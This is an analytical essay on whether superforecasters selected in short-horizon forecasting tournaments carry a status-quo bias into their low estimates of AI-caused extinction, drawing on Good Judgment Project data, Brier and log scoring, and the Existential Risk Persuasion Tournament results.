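# Whether superforecasters are biased toward the status quo on unprecedented AI events

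## Superforecasters, their AI risk estimates and the argument against them

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, where players assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The name dates from a US government research programme of 2011–2015, whose questions mostly concerned world politics and were settled within a year. In 2022 a group of superforecasters estimated the probability that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI specialists in the same exercise.

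Nobody can check either number against the outcome for decades, so anyone who wants to use them has to decide whom to trust. The usual reason for trusting superforecasters is their track record, but some critics doubt that it applies to AI. Their selection argument is that the world mostly stays the same over a few months, so a contest on short-term questions may favour people who expect little to happen, and those people may wrongly expect the same of AI. Judging this argument requires knowing how the original tournaments worked, what the superforecasters were good at, and exactly what they said about AI.

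### The tournaments of 2011–2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran four yearly tournaments under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five university teams competed to find the best ways of drawing probability judgments from crowds and combining them. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Thousands of volunteers gave the project more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Most of the volunteers were American men, and their average age was forty. IARPA (2017) later released the data to the public and found from it that an average of the forecasters with the best past records beats individual forecasters.

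At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them together in elite teams for the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) credits the project's victory to this yearly selection. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo's (2019) review, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If they had only been the luckiest of thousands of volunteers, most should have fallen back towards the average when the questions changed. They were also more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. Working alongside other strong forecasters may explain some of this advantage, but superforecasters were clearly skilled, and the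 selection argument is compatible with that.

Superforecasters showed their skill on questions such as who would take office as President of Russia in 2012 and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Other questions dealt with pandemics, international negotiations and economic shifts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the horizons as a few weeks to several months, while Kokotajlo says the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. IARPA tried to choose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%.

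That last detail gets less attention than the short horizons and probably deserves more. A volunteer could join the top 2% largely without having to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and most of the dispute about AI extinction is over differences of that size.

### Scoring, base rates and the two views

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The organisers average the scores across questions, and lower is better. Mellers and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gives him a 60% chance of staying scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he stays and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he goes. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

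The tournament papers often use an older form of the rule, which adds the squared gaps for both answers and so doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, a forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which Kokotajlo places around the middle of the group. The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14.

The scoring rule does not favour forecasts of little change. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A confident forecast of a coup that happens gets the same score as an equally confident forecast of calm that lasts. So if tournaments do favour people who expect little change, the cause must lie in the questions and in how they turn out.

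Good Judgment's hour of training for its volunteers emphasized base rates, which are how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For the South China Sea question, a forecaster might count how many of the last ten years had a fatal clash there. If the answer were three, 30% would be a sensible starting estimate. Judging a case by the record of similar cases is called the outside view. The inside view reasons from the case's own details and causes, such as which navies are on patrol this year and whether talks have broken down. Tetlock advises beginning with the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. Some evidence supports this order. When trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

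An unprecedented event has no close past case from which to take a base rate, and extinction by AI is a very clear example. A forecaster who wants an outside view of it must borrow a base rate, perhaps from past technological scares or from the extinction of other species, and these give very different starting points. But uniqueness alone doesn't support the critics' argument, because superforecasters did well on the ACE questions, which Mellers and colleagues also describe as forecasts of unique events. The Syrian war, for example, could not be rerun. Mellers and colleagues also note the old argument that every event is unique or ordinary depending on how one draws the reference class. The critics need to claim further that AI catastrophe is further from any usable reference class than Assad's fate was, which seems right, though the difference is a matter of degree.

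### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The low AI estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, published the results. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the idea for the tournament took shape after the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which includes a table of Ord's personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Many people were citing that table, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare it with.

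The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's summaries swap these two numbers. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or existential risk in general, so each specialism was small. There were 14 biorisk experts and about ten nuclear experts, and just over twenty AI experts answered the AI extinction questions in the closing survey. FRI recruited the experts for their knowledge and did not require a forecasting record.

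The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who signed up for such an odd exercise were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Selection could therefore have shaped both groups. This doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate is right, but a critic can't assume that unselected people would give the same estimate as the experts.

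Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost. The work went through four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
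3. FRI merged the teams, so that each new one held both kinds, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and its members could update once more.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing several million words of argument. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It used the second method, called reciprocal scoring, in place of scoring against actual outcomes for questions that run past 2030, because those outcomes won't be known in time to pay participants.

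In their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite being offered money to do so.

The table gives the main median estimates of risk by 2100. Extinction here includes a fall in world population below 5,000. Catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

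| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | about 2% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% (nuclear experts) |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |

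The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI extinction and about six times for AI catastrophe. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger for catastrophe, at about ten points compared with under three for extinction. Which disagreement counts as larger depends on how the estimates will be used, but the two groups are far apart on either measure.

Karger calls the asteroid row a favourite. Before the tournament, he had thought that experts might simply be more worried than superforecasters about everything, perhaps because they were less careful with small probabilities. But the two groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and similar risks, where millions of years of data give a base rate, and disagreed on risks without such a record.

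A critic could cite that pattern as evidence of status quo bias, because superforecasters use a base rate when they have one and may otherwise assume that things will carry on as before. But the pattern would also fit if experts became more alarmed when they had no data to constrain them. The nuclear estimates complicate both explanations. The gap there is about sevenfold, nearly as wide as for AI, although nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which people brought with them to each topic. That sense could be a habit of expecting little change or a habit of expecting the worst.

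Karger also warns that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that all these figures could be too high or too low. The median of 0.38% also doesn't show how much superforecasters' estimates varied. On the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, for instance, the lowest superforecaster estimate was zero and the highest initial estimate was above 20%.

### The selection argument, step by step

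Economists have used these forecasts with very different degrees of respect. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT forecasts as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that this doesn't make them correct. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which sets out illustrative scenarios of AI risk, attributes its 0.38% scenario to the superforecasters and labels it "Nothing Ever Changes", a half-joking summary of the selection argument.

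The forecaster Nuño Sempere stated the argument more fully in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Sempere suggests that people who forecast short-term events may pick up habits that serve them badly over longer periods. One example is the rule of thumb that "things will change more slowly than you think", which works well for next month but may fail for the next thirty years. Such a habit could be hard to drop, because forecasters can tell that an intuition has been useful to them but not where it came from.

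Sempere's second point is about track records: "'Predict no change' in particular might do well, until it doesn't." Suppose a pandemic or some other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so that the wait for one is fifty years on average. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 2% every year will have a slightly worse record than one who says roughly zero, even though 2% is the correct estimate.

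These are two different mechanisms. In one, forecasters learn the habit from feedback. In the other, nobody learns anything: the tournament sorts people who already differ, and those who dismiss rare events float to the top. The selection argument can run on either or on both, and in full it goes like this:

1. Tournaments identify superforecasters by their accuracy on questions that settle within months or a few years.
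2. On such questions the status quo outcome, the answer that leaves things as they were, usually wins.
3. So tournaments favour people who expect little change.
4. Those people carry the habit over to unprecedented events, where it is no longer a good guide.
5. So their low estimates of AI risk reflect the habit more than they reflect evidence about AI.

The history of ACE supports step 1, and one can check step 2 by counting.

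Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 as directly as it may seem to. If every competent forecaster knows that the status quo often holds, expecting it to hold gives nobody an advantage, and the top forecasters may be the people who notice the exceptions. In the Good Judgment data, how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. This seems to be evidence against step 3, although someone who favours the status quo can still make many small updates towards "no".

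Step 4 requires a psychological claim, that superforecasters fail to notice or allow for the difference between a Syrian president and a new kind of technology. Step 5 also requires a premise that usually goes unstated: the reasons superforecasters give for their low numbers don't justify those numbers on their own. If they do, the estimate could be sound even if the habit is real.

Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, is a counterexample of sorts. It also made its name on short-term questions, but it expects much more transformative change from AI than FRI's superforecasters do. Success at short-term questions evidently does not always go with a low estimate. At most it makes one more likely, and the median depends heavily on which successful forecasters an organiser recruits.

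### A strong version and a weak version

People who make this argument can mean either of two things by its conclusion, and they often slide between them.

The strong version of the argument holds that the superforecasters' estimates are biased low. If so, the estimates are still informative, but a reader should adjust the 0.38% upwards. To show that the error runs in this direction, a critic needs either something close to the whole chain of five steps or direct evidence that superforecasters have predicted too little change on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) provides some direct evidence, since superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did, but predicting benchmark scores is very different from predicting extinction.

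On the weak version of the argument, the estimates are not much evidence either way. Skill at questions lasting a few months may not predict skill at questions lasting eighty years. If it doesn't, the 0.38% is the opinion of thoughtful, numerate people with no relevant record. A reader who accepts this has no reason to adjust the number upwards. They should set it aside, or give it the weight they would give any intelligent outsider's view, and return to the arguments about AI. Those arguments might lead them to 10%, or to something lower than 0.38%. The weak version also applies to the AI experts' estimates, because the experts too lack a record on questions of this kind.

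Sempere leans towards the weak version of the argument. The slow-change heuristic suggests a direction for the bias, but Sempere concludes more generally that it is unclear how far short-term skill carries over. Karger and colleagues, who organised the XPT, hold a fairly similar view, acknowledging limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

The two versions also depend on different assumptions. If tournaments turned out not to favour people who expect little change, the strong version would no longer explain why the estimates should be too low, and only the record of AI forecasts would support it. The weak version would be unaffected, because it assumes only that the questions on which superforecasters proved themselves differ from the question about 2100.

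## What forecasting tournaments select for

The first three steps of the selection argument concern tournaments that ended years ago, so they can be checked against data. Step 1 is documented, and step 2 can be checked by counting how often questions ended in the status quo outcome. Step 3, that tournaments favour people who expect little change, is harder to test, because a forecaster who often answers "no" may do so out of habit or because "no" is usually right.

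### How often nothing changes

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project that were open for at most 180 days, and recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. One question, opened in September, asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. It did not. Change occurred on about 19% of the questions, and on 17% to 20% in every subset they analysed, even though IARPA had tried to avoid questions with obvious answers.

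Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a similar history. Its yes-or-no questions usually ask whether something will happen, so "yes" is a rough stand-in for change. Dubrawski quotes a count by Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, that put the historical share of "yes" answers at around 30%. Between March and early July 2020, as Covid spread, the share was 54% overall and 62% in the site's pandemic section.

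Step 2 is therefore true in normal times, but the share of questions where change occurs can shift quickly. A forecaster who was used to saying 30% and kept saying it through the spring of 2020 would have scored about 0.31 on the Metaculus questions, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Superforecasters earned their name on questions where change occurred about a fifth of the time, so we can't learn much from their record about how fast they would adjust if that fraction doubled.

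### What the score rewards

Critics sometimes move from "the status quo usually wins" to "so people who always predict it will win too". The Brier score doesn't work that way, which is easiest to see by splitting it into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate these, researchers sort a person's forecasts into groups by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, averaged in the same way. It is large when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to the rest. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone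 who answers them.

Suppose that 10 of 100 questions end in change. Uncertainty is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Four forecasters might do as follows:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on every question | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60% on the ten changes, 5% on the rest | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 40% on twenty questions, of which eight change, and 2.5% on the rest, of which two change | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |

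Someone who always says 0% scores slightly worse than someone who always says 10%. Both score much worse than the forecaster who gives 60% to the ten changes, even though that forecaster is poorly calibrated (everything given 60% happened). Nobody separates real questions so cleanly. The more realistic forecaster in the last row raises twelve false alarms and misses two of the ten changes, but still beats both people who never vary their answer. A tournament therefore rewards knowing when change will come, and someone who always predicts no change will lose to anyone who can predict when change will come even moderately well.

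The example is consistent with a milder form of step 3. If two people discriminate equally well, the one whose forecasts are closer to the true rate of change will win. So if most volunteers expect too much change, the winners will tend to expect less change than the others.

One detail of the Good Judgment Project's scoring pushed in the opposite direction. The project averaged a forecaster's daily scores within each question before averaging across questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, points out a flaw in this method. When an event happens, the question closes early and the few forecasts made by then decide the whole score, whereas when nothing happens, weeks of later forecasts dilute the early ones.

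If a question is open for two days and the event has a 20% chance of occurring each day, the true probability on the first morning is 36%, but the forecast with the best expected score is about 47%. The scoring rule therefore rewarded forecasters for overstating the chance of change early on. It is unclear whether many of them noticed, but the rule can't explain any excess caution in their forecasts.

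### Traits of good forecasters

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) looked for what good forecasters had in common. They studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years of the tournament and each made at least 30 predictions. The 199 questions were open for an average of 109 days. The main analysis left out the superforecasters because working in elite teams gave them a different experience, but including them did not change the results.

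Accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with both intelligence and political knowledge, and 0.10 with a measure of open-mindedness based on whether people seek out evidence against their own views. It had a correlation of 0.30 with working in a team and 0.17 with training in probability. These correlations are modest, and two other tests of flexible thinking had no significant relationship with accuracy.

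None of these traits is obviously a preference for the status quo, though some could lead people to expect it more often. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who read that most members were in favour might think recognition was close, but someone who knew the institution better would say "no" because the permanent members of the Security Council had many ways to delay a vote. A tournament full of such questions would reward that knowledge.

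The volunteers' skill was also consistent. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Luck can't explain that gap, but a habit of always leaning towards "no" could, since it would give a forecaster a small advantage on question after question if everyone else leaned too far towards "yes".

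The benchmarks in this study don't help rule that out. The average volunteer was on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for random guessing. But change came on only about a fifth of comparable questions, so someone who bet on the status quo every time would probably have been right more often than the average volunteer.

### How much change superforecasters expected

Satopää and colleagues used the recoded questions for a more direct test, splitting forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information. They explain the terms with a game in which someone predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which has a 25% chance. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and will say 36%. One who learns the result of the first toss has partial information, and will say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails.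 One who reacts to the toss of a different coin adds noise, because the forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

On the recoded questions, positive bias means expecting too much change, and negative bias too little. The table shows estimates for forecasts made 30 days before resolution on 140 questions, about 20% of which ended in change. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. The average forecasts are calculated from the model's estimates, and the first two rows show what a person would have scored by always giving the same answer.

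| Forecaster | Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise | Average forecast of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | about 0.20 | – | – | – | 0% |
| Always 20% | about 0.16 | – | – | – | 20% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | about 37% |
| Trained teams | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | about 31% |
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | about 21% |

Untrained volunteers did about as well as someone who always predicted no change. They gave change an average probability of 37%, but it happened only 20% of the time, and they would have scored better by answering 20% to every question. Superforecasters expected much less change than the volunteers, so step 3 is right about the direction of the selection. But their average was about correct. The 95% interval for their bias runs from −0.30 to 0.12, so the data don't show that they expected too little change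 at this stage.

Nor was expecting less change the main reason they won. Replacing an untrained volunteer's forecasts with a constant 20% would have cut the score from 0.19 to about 0.16. Getting from there to 0.08 took discrimination, which no fixed habit can supply. (In the XPT, a no-change forecast did beat individual forecasters, so this advantage isn't guaranteed on every kind of question.)

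The model gives a similar division. Superforecasters improved on untrained individuals' Brier score by 23.5% through less noise, 15% through less bias and 8.1% through better information. Lower bias therefore accounts for about a third of the explained gain, but it is also the least certain part. The estimated probability that superforecasters were less biased is 90% in the comparison with untrained individuals and only 73% in the comparison with trained teams. The corresponding probabilities for noise and information are close to 100% in both comparisons.

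Less noisy forecasts can look like a preference for the status quo. When change is rare, random errors have more room to push a forecast up than down. Forecasts with no bias but as much noise as the untrained volunteers' would still have averaged about 28%. So the superforecasters' average was lower partly because their forecasts were less noisy, regardless of how often they expected change.

Training explains little of the lower expectation of change in these data. Good Judgment's training told people to start from base rates, but among individuals it moved the bias only from 0.46 to 0.45, and nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Working in teams lowered the bias modestly. The bias was lowest in the group that the organisers had selected for accuracy and then put together. This fits the idea that tournaments sort people more than they teach them, but the comparison can't separate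 the effect of selection from that of working in an elite team.

In their later chapter on risk assessment, Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate. Rounding would have had little effect if superforecasters had won by giving probabilities close to zero nearly every time. Zeckhauser and co-authors (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts and found that coarser probabilities were consistently less accurate. This result did not depend on extreme probabilities or short horizons, so the distinctions that good forecasters drew in the middle of the scale also carried information.

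### The last ten days

The critics' best evidence in the Good Judgment data comes from roughly the last ten days before a question was resolved. The superforecasters' average forecast fell below the true rate of change in that period, and they were more biased than ordinary trained teams, whose average stayed above it.

Satopää and colleagues suspect that the cause was competition. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but superforecasters may have wanted above all to come first. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance and reports 0.5%. The score improves from 0.0025 to almost zero if the event doesn't happen, but worsens from about 0.90 to 0.99 if it does. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, but on ten independent questions of this kind there is a 60% chance that none of the events occurs and the exaggerator finishes ahead.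 In slides with the same title as the paper, Satopää (2023) lists as a key finding that tournaments "may over-incentivize" top performers.

This explanation is plausible, but I would not rely on it heavily. A gain of 0.0025 on a question could decide only a very close race. Among events to which superforecasters gave an average probability of less than 5% five days before the end, 1% occurred, which by itself is compatible with good calibration. Satopää and colleagues also think the superforecasters reported more extreme beliefs than they held. If so, the tendency should fade when nobody can win by exaggerating, as on the XPT's questions about 2100. But it could also become a habit after several years of competing, and these data can't show which happens. The size of the error would matter most for very small probabilities, which a few hundred questions can barely test.

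### Updating and time spans

Frequent updating is the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy, but it is evidence against step 3 only if forecasters do more than gradually move their forecasts towards "no". The average volunteer in the study of 743 people made only 1.6 forecasts per question, while the most active made 6.3.

If a question has a 20% chance of change over 100 days, and the risk is the same each day, the right forecast after 50 days without change is about 11%. Forecasters who lower their number slightly each day may therefore only be accounting for the time that has passed, as the project's training told them to do. Someone who forecasts 20% at the start and never updates is still at 20% on the last day. Satopää and colleagues carried old forecasts forward until the forecaster changed them, so failure to update may explain part of the ordinary volunteers' bias towards change.

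Frequent updaters may therefore owe part of their accuracy to keeping track of the dates. Updating does show attention, which also helps people notice when a change is coming, but it can't show that frequent updaters are good at anticipating large breaks. Some tournament researchers would agree. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expect the heroes of tournaments on such risks to be "short-range belief updaters" more often than long-view visionaries.

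Barbara Mellers also tested whether forecasters adjust their estimates to the time span in a question. She asked one random group of superforecasters how likely Assad's regime was to fall within three months, asked another group about six months, and did the same with regular forecasters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that people would ignore the time span and answer an easier question about how shaky the regime looked.

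On a question about Syria, regular forecasters gave a probability of 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. With a constant monthly risk, 15% over three months implies about 28% over six, so the superforecasters were close to consistent. The regular forecasters' 40% should have become 64%. Syria was an unusually stark case, and regular forecasters did respond somewhat to the dates on other questions.

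When the window doubled from three months to six, superforecasters raised their probability of the regime's fall by more than half. Someone with a fixed belief that nothing ever happens would have had no reason to raise it. A critic can still point out that superforecasters gave the fall a much lower probability than others did over both periods. But the same monthly risk over ten years would put the chance of the regime falling above 99%. The test shows that a low forecast for the next few months need not come with a low forecast for the long run, though it covers only three and six months and doesn't show that superforecasters would extend the calculation to ten years.

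### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The selection argument also depends on how selective the tournaments were. If superforecasters are a rare elite, the tournaments were highly selective and could have selected for a habit of favoring the status quo along with skill. The most famous evidence that they are an elite is the claim that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported something close to this in November 2013, and Satopää still presented it as fact in 2023.

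The study usually cited for the claim doesn't make that comparison. Seth Goldstein, who managed IARPA's programme, and his colleagues used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with several of the Good Judgment Project's methods for combining forecasts. The best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, but it drew on thousands of regular volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

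Much of the advantage may have come from how the project combined the forecasts. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group traded in its own prediction market, technicalities and colleagues found. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The review at first credited the win to superforecasters too, but its authors corrected this after a reader objected in the comments.

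Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, have since acknowledged that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts. Their indirect evidence is that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the analysts one year, and a superforecaster-only market was about as accurate as that method the next year. This makes it likely that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, though the two comparisons used different questions.

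Even a clear win would be hard to interpret, because the analysts weren't a random sample of their profession. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market (2019)* describes them as a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. Many were probably also forecasting outside their own field. One reader of the review gave the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble.

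Nobody in this dispute contests that superforecasters were much more accurate than other volunteers. But that was a fairly low bar, because the untrained volunteers did about as well as someone who answered 0% to every question. technicalities and colleagues suggest, with only 33% confidence, that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters.

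If tournaments selected forecasters less strictly than the popular story implies, there is less reason to think that superforecasters are exceptionally skilled or that selection left them with a strong status quo bias. A weak filter can't have concentrated that bias very much, so the strong version of the selection argument is harder to defend. But the weak version gains support, because readers have less reason to defer to superforecasters on a subject where they have no special knowledge.

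## Why a short record cannot tell a small risk from none

Questions from 2011–2015 could show whether a forecaster could tell a 20% chance from a 40% chance. The dispute about AI extinction is between estimates of 0.38% and 3%, and forecasters can be wrong about probabilities that small for decades without noticeably worsening their record.

Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose two forecasters predict it every January, one correctly saying 2% and the other saying 0%. The chance that 20 years pass without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In that case, the forecaster who said 0% has a perfect Brier score of 0, while the one who said 2% has a score of 0.0004. Over a four-year programme like IARPA's, the chance of no catastrophe is 92%.

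A catastrophe usually puts the correct forecaster, who said 2%, ahead of the one who said 0%. In the year it arrives, the 0% forecaster scores 1 and the 2% forecaster scores 0.98², or about 0.96. The difference of 0.0396 offsets 99 quiet years at 0.0004 each, so the correct forecaster takes the lead if the catastrophe comes within the first 99 years. The chance of that is 86%, but a tournament might have to run for decades before it happens.

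The 0% forecaster's lead is also tiny, at 0.008 in total after 20 years without the event. On a single ordinary question, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens gains 0.07 over someone who gives it 60%, nearly nine times as much.

### What a wrong small number costs

The general cost follows from the expected Brier score for stating *q* when the true probability is *p*, which expands like this:

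*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²

If an event has probability *p*, a forecaster who states *q* has an expected score of *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², and one who states *p* has an expected score of *p* − *p*². The difference is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², or (*p* − *q*)², so the expected penalty for stating the wrong probability is the square of the error.

Suppose the AI experts' 3% is correct and a forecaster says 0.38%. The penalty is 0.0262², or about 0.0007 per question. Saying 47.4% when the truth is 50% carries about the same penalty. Hardly anyone would care about that error, but saying 0.38% makes the risk look about eight times smaller than it is.

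The log score treats them very differently. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the best score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. This table compares the two rules, using natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if nothing happens | Log score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
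| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.992 | −0.004 | −5.57 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | −0.030 | −3.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If an event happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0% and 3% differ by only about 6%, so a forecaster who called it impossible can make up the loss on later questions. The log score gives a forecast of 0% on something that happens an infinite penalty, which no later score can offset. This is one reason Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that tournaments on existential risk use log scoring.

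Some XPT forecasters would have taken that gamble. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Grilo supposes they meant that the chance was astronomically low. That is probably right, but a forecaster who expected a log score would have had a strong reason to enter a tiny probability instead of zero.

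The other answers varied widely. Grilo converted them to yearly risks, left out the zeros, and found that the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th. Converted back to total risks by 2100, those percentiles are roughly one in a million and 37%. The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts in the lower part of this range. If the true risk were 0.38%, a forecast of one in a million would worsen the expected score by 0.000014 per question.

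### How many questions it would take

The expected gap in log score between a forecaster who states the true *p* and one who states *q* is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 3% and *q* = 0.38%, this is 0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267, or about 0.036. That is more than 25 times the loss from saying 47.4% instead of 50%.

If two forecasters answer a set of independent questions, the difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of how many times more likely the outcomes were under one's forecasts than the other's. Someone who begins undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one forecaster needs a difference of ln 20, or about 3. With an average gap of 0.036 per question, reaching that difference takes roughly 83 questions.

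This is only an average. If each of 83 events has a 3% chance, the expected number that happen is about 2.5, but at least three must happen for the evidence to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1. The chance of three or more is about 46%. There is also an 8% chance that none happens, in which case the evidence favours the wrong forecaster by 9 to 1.

If 0.38% is the true figure, the expected gap falls to about 0.019, and the average number of questions needed rises to 160. Most of the evidence for a very low probability comes from events not happening, and each of those outcomes is only slightly more likely under 0.38% than under 3%.

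The log score and the Brier score use the same forecasts and outcomes, so the log score adds no information. It does give forecasters a reason to think about the difference between 3% and 0.38%, and it shows analysts how much they can learn from the outcomes, but neither benefit helps much without the 83 questions.

### Why no such set exists for extinction

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so any record that people can read will contain zero extinctions, whether the true risk was 0.38% or 3%. XPT forecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but these periods overlap, so the three questions are not independent.

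Asking about each year separately wouldn't help, because the yearly results would together provide the same small amount of evidence as the single outcome in 2100. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without AI having wiped it out. The superforecasters' median probability for that outcome was 99.62% and the AI experts' was 97%, so the outcome was 99.62/97, or 1.027, times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then put the chance that the superforecasters' was the better one at 50.7%.

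Waiting until the questions resolve won't show who was right either. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to learn the answer, and if it doesn't, that outcome will fit both estimates almost equally well.

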